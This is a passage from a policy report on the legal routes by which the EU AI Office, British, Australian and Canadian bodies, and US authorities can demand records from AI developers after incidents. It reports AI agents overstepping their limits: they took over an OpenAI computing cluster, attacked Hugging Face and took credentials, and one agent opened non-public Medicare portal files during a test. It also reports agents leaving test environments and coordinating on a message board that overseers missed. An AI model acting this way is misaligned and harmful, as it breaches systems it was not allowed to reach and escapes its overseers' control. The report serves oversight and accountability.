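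The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider any contract an expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the company being tested can raise concerns about an appointment. METR knows the 2026 incidents unusually well because it worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but under these rules that work could count against appointing it.

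### What refusal costs

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The same cap applies to ignoring a request and to breaking the underlying rules, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer.

A fine of three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million, though the Commission would base any fine on revenue from the previous full financial year.

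To fine a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

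To prevent serious damage, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement. It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine (quoted in Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

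The EU amended the Act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can now inspect company premises. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that this power, like a new power to interview people, covers certain AI systems, such as products whose maker also built the underlying model, which probably include ChatGPT.

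An official investigating the OpenAI computing cluster that AI agents took over on 19 July would have to rely mainly on the Act's rules on AI models. Those rules might let an evaluator access the cluster to test a model, but not search the office for emails.

### Who has to go through the AI Office

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale follow EU rules. They cannot enforce the Act's rules on AI models themselves, but under Article 88 they may ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work under the Act. The article sets no deadline for the Commission to reply.

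National authorities have a stronger route when they are investigating a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many tools used in hiring, education and credit. For example, a Dutch authority investigating a recruitment tool that a small firm built on an OpenAI model can question the firm directly. If the authority has also tried to get information about the OpenAI model and cannot finish its investigation without it, Article 75(3) of the original Act lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then enforce access to the information and, within 30 days, supply whatever it considers relevant. The Omnibus changed parts of Article 75, so the current wording may differ.

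This route would not have helped a national authority in July, because the attacking agents were not part of a high-risk system. The authority could have asked the Commission to act, and the police could have used their ordinary powers to investigate crime.

National authorities apparently cannot request technical documentation directly from companies such as OpenAI. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, companies supply the documentation only after a request from the AI Office, and Article 88 supports the same reading. Article 53 is confusing because it describes the documentation as available on request to national authorities too, which might suggest that they can ask companies themselves.

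Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a narrower power. Article 77 of the original Act let them request documentation about the high-risk systems they supervise. If the documentation was not enough, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have sent their document requests through that authority too. Neither version clearly gives them a right to a model provider's records. Data protection authorities, however, can demand information directly under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, when personal data is involved.

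The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and this may lead to an evaluation. In both cases, the Commission decides whether to act.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about that model's provider. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office also has a tool that lets insiders report anonymously. Its separate complaints tool for the public does not cover the rules for models.

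| Requester | Route to the model provider | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, through the AI Office | Request for information (Article 91) | Set in the request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Commission, through the AI Office | Decision requiring access to a model (Article 92) | Set in the decision | Same fine |
| Market surveillance authority investigating a high-risk system | Reasoned request to the AI Office (Article 75(3), original text) | AI Office supplies information within 30 days | Commission can fine the provider if it ignores the resulting request |
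| Market surveillance authority in other cases | Asks the Commission to use its powers (Article 88) | None | None unless the Commission acts |
| Fundamental rights authority | No clear route; documents on high-risk systems only (Article 77) | None fixed for documents | National penalties, not the model fines |
| Scientific panel | Asks for an information request (Article 91), or sends an alert (Article 90) | None for the provider until the Commission acts | None unless the Commission acts |
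| Company using the model in its own product | Complaint to the AI Office (Article 89) | None | None unless the Commission acts |

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has probably seen some of the requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak reported them on 26 August.

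Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The second asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data, because they had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48, by contrast, reports that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. If Mondaq is right, the figure of 30 is not a good measure of how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

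Mätzler notes that the AI Office headed these documents "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and Mondaq reports that the same is now true of simple requests about AI systems. For AI models, however, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others and requires the provider to answer. A company that refused would probably lose, but the heading gives its lawyers an argument that the AI Office could easily have avoided.

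Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that both companies had received requests after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These may be the August requests, since Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described their subjects in almost the same terms.

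The Commission later asked both companies for more. In Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a summary of reporting by Rapporteur lists the questions:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- what the companies had changed in response
- whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The first is close to the question that neither company had answered for Casar.

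By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies, though none appears to be public. By early December it had not announced an evaluation, a fine or an order against either company.

It might first have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute this. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI describes the model behind the intrusion as internal and never on sale. Virkkunen replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

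The Commission has a better case for questioning OpenAI about the attack than for punishing the company over it. OpenAI sells other models in the EU, and how it contains its agents is relevant to whether it manages those models' risks properly. A fine for failing to report an incident that involved an unreleased model would be harder to defend in court.

### What Code signatories send without being asked

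Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. Independent experts drew up the Code in 2025, and Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Its Safety and Security chapter sets fixed reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

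| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the cause and the company's response. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and requires much less detail.

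If the Code applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first report was due no later than 26 July, five days after it announced that its models were responsible. Commission officials quoted by Foo said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before telling the public. OpenAI therefore seems to have informed the Commission in time, although it is unclear whether either company filed a formal report.

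Signatories also send the AI Office their safety framework, which sets out how they will assess and limit severe risks. When they release a systemic-risk model, they send a report on its risks and safeguards, and they update that report at least every six months for their most capable models. An official should read these documents before writing a request. If an answer conflicts with them, the official would have good reason to ask for the underlying records.

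A company can decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information and access.

### The case for one requester

The Digital Omnibus says supervisors should avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement. The central route does this well because OpenAI gets one set of questions with one definition of an incident, instead of several as in the United States.

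A single office can also hire people who understand the answers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. It would be wasteful for each of 27 countries to build a team like this.

But 40 people is not many to assess the world's leading developers, and national authorities have to wait while the AI Office deals with its own priorities. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn that the strictest rules still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

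If the AI Office is slow or cautious, national authorities such as Spain's or Poland's can do little about it. Unlike US state attorneys general, they have no power of their own over model providers under the Act. The Commission is also trying to persuade the US to join a global AI agreement, which might make it reluctant to fine American companies. There is no evidence of such reluctance, but The Next Web points out that the AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers, so outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

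A national authority can improve its chances of getting the AI Office's help by naming the model, explaining which part of its investigation is stuck, showing what it has already tried, and attaching draft questions that the AI Office could send under Article 91 with few changes.

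## Requests by the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada

In 2026, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada had no law on frontier models like the one that lets the European Commission fine developers for ignoring its questions about a model. Most of the records they wanted were in the United States. Each government therefore had to find an older law that covered the information and a way to enforce it against a foreign company.

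### British select committees

The House of Commons lets its select committees, most of which scrutinise government departments, send for "persons, papers and records". A committee normally starts by inviting a witness. If the witness declines, the committee can vote to order them to attend or to produce documents. It does not have to suspect wrongdoing or ask a court.

Enforcement is weak even inside the United Kingdom. A Commons committee can only report a refusal to the whole House, which can declare the person in contempt. The House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth century. In 2019 it found Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing to appear. It only formally admonished him, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months later.

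A summons has no force against someone who stays abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee that was investigating Facebook. The committee did get internal Facebook documents from Ted Kramer, an American whose company had obtained them and was suing Facebook in California. While Kramer was in London on business, the committee sent the serjeant at arms, the official who enforces the House's orders, to his hotel. Kramer handed over the documents, although a Californian judge had sealed them, and the committee published about 250 pages.

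A committee that wants an American developer's records should therefore find out whether anyone in Britain, such as an employee, contractor or auditor, has a copy. Records are easier to get from Google DeepMind than from OpenAI or Anthropic because Google DeepMind's headquarters and many of its senior staff are in London.

### British regulators

Three British regulators can send an information notice, a legal demand for documents or answers. The UK AI Security Institute cannot, since it tests models by agreement.

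| Regulator | What it can ask about | Maximum fine for not answering | Recent case involving an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Illegal and harmful content online | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | xAI's Grok, 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Use of personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | xAI's Grok, 2026 |
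| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines | Google's search business, including AI-generated answers, 2025 |

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation of the social network X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. It also demanded answers from xAI, Grok's developer, but said the Online Safety Act did not cover everything a chatbot produces. The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigations of X and xAI in February. Neither regulator made clear in its announcement whether xAI had received a formal notice.

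A British notice can cover records in another country. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Competition and Markets Authority could demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen during a cartel investigation. Fines are harder to collect from a company with no assets or business in Britain. Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its notices. 4chan refused to pay and was already suing Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI would find it harder to refuse because it has a London office and many paying British customers.

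None of these regulators could easily have investigated the Hugging Face attack as a safety failure. The Information Commissioner's Office could have asked about any personal data that the agents took, and the Competition and Markets Authority could have asked whether OpenAI had misled consumers. Neither has an obvious reason to ask how often OpenAI's agents escape their test environments.

### The Medicare portal

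Australia learned about its own incident only because OpenAI reported it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, this happened during OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model. OpenAI said the agent did not reach any personal health records. The company discovered the access in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September.

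The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before that email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. But the meeting produced no formal notice of it, so ministers should not assume that a chief executive with whom they are on friendly terms will tell them bad news.

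Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents took data from at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Two parliamentary committees were already studying AI. A Senate inquiry chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to attend a hearing in Canberra on 1 October. Both declined, citing the short notice, and Anthropic asked for another date. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) may have led readers to think that they had to attend.

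OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a hearing of the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that this committee had not asked Altman to appear, but The Straits Times reported that he had declined. In either case, OpenAI chose which committee to appear before and whom to send.

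### What the Sydney hearing obtained

Both houses of the Australian parliament set up the joint committee by resolution in August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Such resolutions normally give a committee the power to summon witnesses and documents. For contempt, either house can jail a person for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI.

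The committee could not have forced Altman to leave California. It could have summoned OpenAI's Australian staff, but they might have known little about a test conducted in the United States. Kwon came to Sydney voluntarily. Once he was there, the committee could in principle have ordered him to answer a question, though it does not seem to have needed to.

Kwon apologised and gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might never have discovered the breach without the email. He also said OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites.

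The committee learned that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. In August, US House members had asked whether the company had found every incident, but they got no answer. Kwon's statement suggests that OpenAI still did not know in October. Information Age reports that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. This figure gives some idea of the scale, although it counts organisations rather than incidents.

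Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that the company had searched its transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government websites. The committee could not independently check either company's search, and it does not appear to have demanded logs.

Australian courts generally cannot use a witness's testimony to a parliamentary committee when deciding whether a company broke the law, and British courts follow a similar rule. A regulator that wanted to act on Kwon's admissions would have to obtain the evidence again.

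### What Australia learned in private, and what followed

The government also conducted a rapid review of the incident, working with Services Australia, the Australian AI Safety Institute and its cyber agencies. It published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI gave the reviewers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts tabled in parliament in November show delays and worries among officials in Canberra. Legislators can often obtain their own government's correspondence with a foreign company even when they cannot get the company's records.

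Police have stronger powers than a committee, but HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report itself. HeadTopics also says the agent broke no existing law, but that is hard to know without an investigation.

Australia's regulators had little basis for a demand. Its eSafety Commissioner can require online services to explain how they protect users, and in October 2025 she sent legal notices to four makers of companion chatbots, including the maker of Character.AI. This power concerns harm to people using a service. The privacy commissioner would also have had difficulty demanding the files if, as OpenAI said, they contained no personal records.

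On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the AI review. One was to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI incidents by a deadline, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no duty and set no start date. The government also proposed binding standards, enforced by a new regulator, that would require frontier developers to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation. OpenAI told a hearing it would welcome mandatory reporting.

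The joint committee's final report went further and recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside the developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommended that regulators be barred from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to report, though they could still investigate independently. This resembles the protection that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it might have encouraged OpenAI to report in August. However, a company could also avoid a penalty for a serious incident if investigators found no other evidence.

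### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canadian officials wanted one user's conversations and OpenAI's rules for contacting the police. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on shooting suspect’s ChatGPT use*, about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company decided there was no credible or imminent threat.

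On 23 February the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that he had "summoned" OpenAI's senior safety team to Ottawa, a word repeated in CNA's *Canada summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after school shooting*. A minister has no legal power to summon a company's staff, but the team agreed to meet the next day. Solomon was disappointed with the meeting.

He got more from a video call with Altman on 4 March. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) lists what Altman agreed to provide:

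- a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify dangerous users
- a direct contact for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP)
- a review of old cases under the new rules, with any that the company should have reported going to the RCMP.

Solomon also planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's model. These commitments were useful, especially the review of old cases, but none was legally binding. The police seem to have received the most sensitive material. OpenAI said it had approached the RCMP itself after the shooting with information about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, according to TAG24's *Canada summons OpenAI leadership to explain failure*.

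Canadian parliamentary committees can summon people and records much as British ones can, and they also struggle to enforce summonses abroad. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg ignored summonses from a House of Commons committee, which could do little more than threaten to serve them again if they visited Canada. No federal committee appears to have summoned OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, and it is unclear whether OpenAI voluntarily gave documents to any committee.

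In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and its applications' interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. By 30 October, the commissioner still did not have the material, and OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

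OpenAI may struggle to argue that a provincial regulator has no authority over an American company. On 18 February, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld an order against Clearview AI, a US company that had collected British Columbians' photographs from the internet for facial recognition. The court found that Clearview's online activities had a "real and substantial connection" to the province, as Hung (2026) explains in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information And Privacy Commissioner)*. OpenAI's connection looks at least as strong, since Van Rootselaar used its product there. OpenAI could still argue that the order against it is too broad.

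The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced in September that the province had sued OpenAI in California, and said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the province can demand evidence through discovery, and a California judge can enforce the demand directly. In March, Castanet's *Should OpenAI apologize to Tumbler Ridge residents* (2026) reported that Sharma hoped OpenAI would share what it knew with the coroner's inquest.

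OpenAI has cooperated with Canadian regulators before. The federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones spent about three years investigating how it trained ChatGPT, and the federal commissioner called the company open and responsive, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. The investigation focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings*. By the time the commissioners published their findings in May 2026, OpenAI had retired the models they found in violation of privacy laws.

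### Where the leverage comes from

Local users can give a regulator authority over a company with no office in the country, as the Clearview case shows. A local office gives officials somewhere to deliver a demand and staff they can summon. Local revenue gives the company something to lose if it refuses, and Ofcom had little such leverage over 4chan.

Developers also want things from these governments, which gives them a reason to cooperate. AI companies were asking Australia to relax its copyright law so that they could train models on books and music, and they were expanding their operations there. This may explain why OpenAI flew a senior executive to Sydney when nobody could have forced it to. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with the country on how developers identify and disclose such incidents. Companies have less reason to cooperate once they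 have what they wanted, or if the country's market is small enough to abandon.

Agreements with the United States let police in Britain and Australia order some electronic records directly from American companies when investigating serious crimes. Canada began negotiating a similar agreement in 2022. The British and Australian agreements do not allow police to target Americans or American companies, so they are much better suited to requesting a local suspect's chats than OpenAI's own logs.

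A government that buys AI services can write a reporting duty into the contract. Britain's Ministry of Justice, for example, agreed in October 2025 to provide ChatGPT to 2,500 staff. An ordinary contract would cover only the service the ministry bought, not an unreleased model that broke into a government website during a test. Officials should ask the company to notify a named officer of any unauthorised access to government systems by any of its models, within a fixed number of hours of discovery. If Australia had had such a contract with OpenAI, the company would have had to notify the named officer in August.

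## What developers can withhold and how government must guard the rest

A developer usually hands over some of the requested records and objects to providing the rest. An objection that would defeat an FTC demand may fail against a Senate committee, so officials need to know which objections would hold against their own agency or committee. They also need to know the rules for protecting what they receive, because a developer that expects a leak will hand over less.

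The table shows how well each objection works against a legal demand.

| Objection | US agency or attorney general | Congressional committee | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or too burdensome | Often narrows a demand, rarely defeats it | Mostly a matter for negotiation | Can defeat a request that does not explain its purpose |
| Legal advice | Strong | Largely at the committee's discretion | Strong for independent EU lawyers, probably not for in-house ones |
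| Trade secrets | Earns protection, not refusal | Earns protection only if the committee agrees | Earns protection, not refusal |
| Constitutional or fundamental rights | Strong against surprise inspections, weak against demands for documents | Helps individual witnesses more than companies | Companies need not admit an infringement |
| Contents of users' communications | Strong without a warrant | Probably strong | Unclear; US and EU law may conflict |
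| Contract with an evaluator | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Security risk | A reason for conditions | A reason for conditions | A reason for conditions |

### Relevance and burden

US judges enforce most agency demands under the lenient *Morton Salt* test, so a developer is more likely to narrow a demand than to avoid it entirely. If a government sues in federal court, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to weigh the value of the evidence against the cost of producing it.

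The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million and hand over only the relevant ones. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Even conversations that did not reproduce the publishers' work could bear on OpenAI's defence. A state that wanted a random sample of test runs could similarly argue that it needs to see the uneventful runs to tell how common the bad ones are.

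A congressional committee has to explain how its questions relate to its inquiry, but it chooses what to investigate. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a broad subpoena because the committee's investigation was equally broad. Developers therefore tend to bargain. *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* (Atkinson, Das and Favre, 2026) advises companies to propose narrower categories of documents, or written answers in place of long document requests. A committee may lose little by accepting narrower categories if its own staff choose them, but it gives up much more by accepting written answers, because it won't have the records it would need to check them.

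The European Commission has to be careful how it states its reasons for requesting information. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a demand for information in a competition case because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. The AI Act also requires a request to state its purpose, so a developer could use the same argument against a request that only repeated the Act's wording.

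### Legal advice

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court stopped the tax authorities from obtaining employees' answers to questions from a drug company's lawyers, who were investigating suspicious payments abroad. But the Court held that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. OpenAI could withhold an engineer's memo to its lawyers about the alert of 27 June, but the engineer would still have to answer questions under oath about when the alert arrived and who saw it.

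A separate rule, from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare for expected litigation. OpenAI may try to use this rule for the work of CrowdStrike, a security company it described as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", but that description might not be enough. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had overseen the work, because the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway. OpenAI's claim might also be weaker because it used CrowdStrike to check findings for its public account. OpenAI would have even more trouble protecting METR's and Redwood's notes, since it presented their review as an independent assessment.

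Congressional committees claim the right to decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege. In *Trump v. Mazars*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep the privilege, but this remark was not part of the ruling. Atkinson and colleagues describe two later cases that did not settle the question. The House committee investigating the attack of 6 January 2021 reserved the argument that it could override the privilege but did not press it. In *Bragg v. Jordan* (2023), a judge refused to decide the question before a committee had overruled an objection.

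A developer may also withhold legal advice from an official it trusts because sharing it voluntarily could let others obtain it. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that voluntarily giving privileged documents to prosecutors had waived the privilege against everyone else, despite a confidentiality agreement. A company willing to share a legal memo may therefore ask for a subpoena first, so it can later argue that the disclosure was not voluntary. Officials who can issue subpoenas should not take this request as hostility.

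The privilege is narrower in EU competition investigations. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that it does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. An older case limits it to independent lawyers qualified in Europe, so it could exclude OpenAI's communications with its American law firms. The courts would probably apply the same rules under the AI Act, but they don't seem to have ruled on this yet.

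### Trade secrets

Developers often say that a record would reveal how they train their models. That may well be true, but trade secrets have no absolute privilege, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). A court will normally order the company to produce the record and restrict who may see it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, argued in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) that reviewers already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

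The trade secret objection is stronger when officials want to publish the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may owe a company compensation if an agency promises to keep a secret and then discloses it. Officials should therefore promise no more secrecy than the law requires, and should ask the company to mark the exact passages it considers secret rather than every page.

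### Constitutional objections

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gives companies little protection against a demand for documents. The Supreme Court ruled in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946) that an agency doesn't need a warrant for such a demand, but its purpose must be lawful and the demand must be relevant and reasonably specific. Companies have more protection against inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the private areas of a business without its consent.

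Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development is unlikely to become the fifth while so few rules apply to it. Any law that creates AI inspectors should therefore provide for a warrant, or let the company challenge an inspection before it is punished for refusing.

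A company also has no right against self-incrimination, as the Court confirmed in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), so it must hand over documents even if they prove an offence. Individual employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them personally, including questions from Congress. EU law gives companies some protection. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission can demand facts and existing documents in a competition case but cannot make a company admit an infringement. A regulator could more safely ask "How many agents left their test environments?" than "How many times did you fail to contain your agents?"

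The First Amendment matters most for ongoing reporting requirements. California once required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional compelled speech because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, states can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. Neither case settles what a state can require about AI safety. A requirement to report the number of incidents looks easier to defend than a requirement to give an opinion on catastrophic risk.

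### Users' conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. A US law enforcement agency can get the contents with a warrant. The Act seems to allow a subpoena for some older messages, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email. The FTC and state attorneys general therefore cannot rely on an ordinary civil subpoena for other people's private messages. The Act also has no express exception for Congress.

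It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbot conversations, which are partly messages and partly instructions to a program. Companies can disclose contents with the user's consent. They can also voluntarily give contents to US authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. Foreign officials usually have to ask the US Justice Department for help, unless their country has an agreement with the US, as Britain does.

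None of this would protect the logs of the July attack, because the agents were working for OpenAI itself and no customer's messages were involved. If some logs did contain customer data, OpenAI could remove it and produce the rest.

### Contracts and security risks

A confidentiality agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator is unlikely to defeat a subpoena, whichever of them invokes it. A federal court in New York explained in *Grumman Aerospace v. Titanium Metals* (1981) that private parties cannot use a contract to keep relevant evidence out of a lawsuit. The contract can still require the evaluator to warn the developer, which gives the developer time to object. An official who asks for the evaluator's help without compelling it will probably have to accept the contract's terms.

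An evaluator can hand over only the records it holds. According to The Indian Express, METR's and Redwood's researchers could study the logs only inside OpenAI's offices, so a subpoena to METR would produce notes and drafts but not the logs themselves.

Security is often the most persuasive reason not to copy sensitive material. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, and the July logs contain working attack methods. But danger alone does not give a company a legal privilege to withhold material. The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, and the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that a private party can neither claim nor waive it. A company can ask a judge for a protective order that limits copying, and a legislator or agency that wants to avoid a dispute can offer similar limits at the start.

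Security reasons for withholding information can also expire. By 20 July, Hugging Face had replaced at least two of the credentials that OpenAI found its agents had taken, and OpenAI worked with JFrog to test fixes for the flaws in its software. An official should ask the company which danger justifies each deletion and when that danger will end.

### What OpenAI kept back

A company can withhold a great deal without redacting anything. In its August report, OpenAI called one affected third party "Organization 1" and referred to its unreleased models only by description. It wrote that the significance of the agents' message board had not been apparent to "leaders responsible for incident detection and response", but it named neither those leaders nor the internal team that had seen an agent using such a board in late May. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment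 incidents. Officials who want to know why nobody acted in May should ask for that review.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI's report for including essentially none of the models' verbatim reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI might have had good reasons for some of these omissions, such as protecting a company whose customer had exposed a password, but readers cannot object to omissions they don't know about.

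METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's limits because they had no power to demand anything. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI also restricted them to seven questions. Wijk and colleagues could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's investigation and repairs were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

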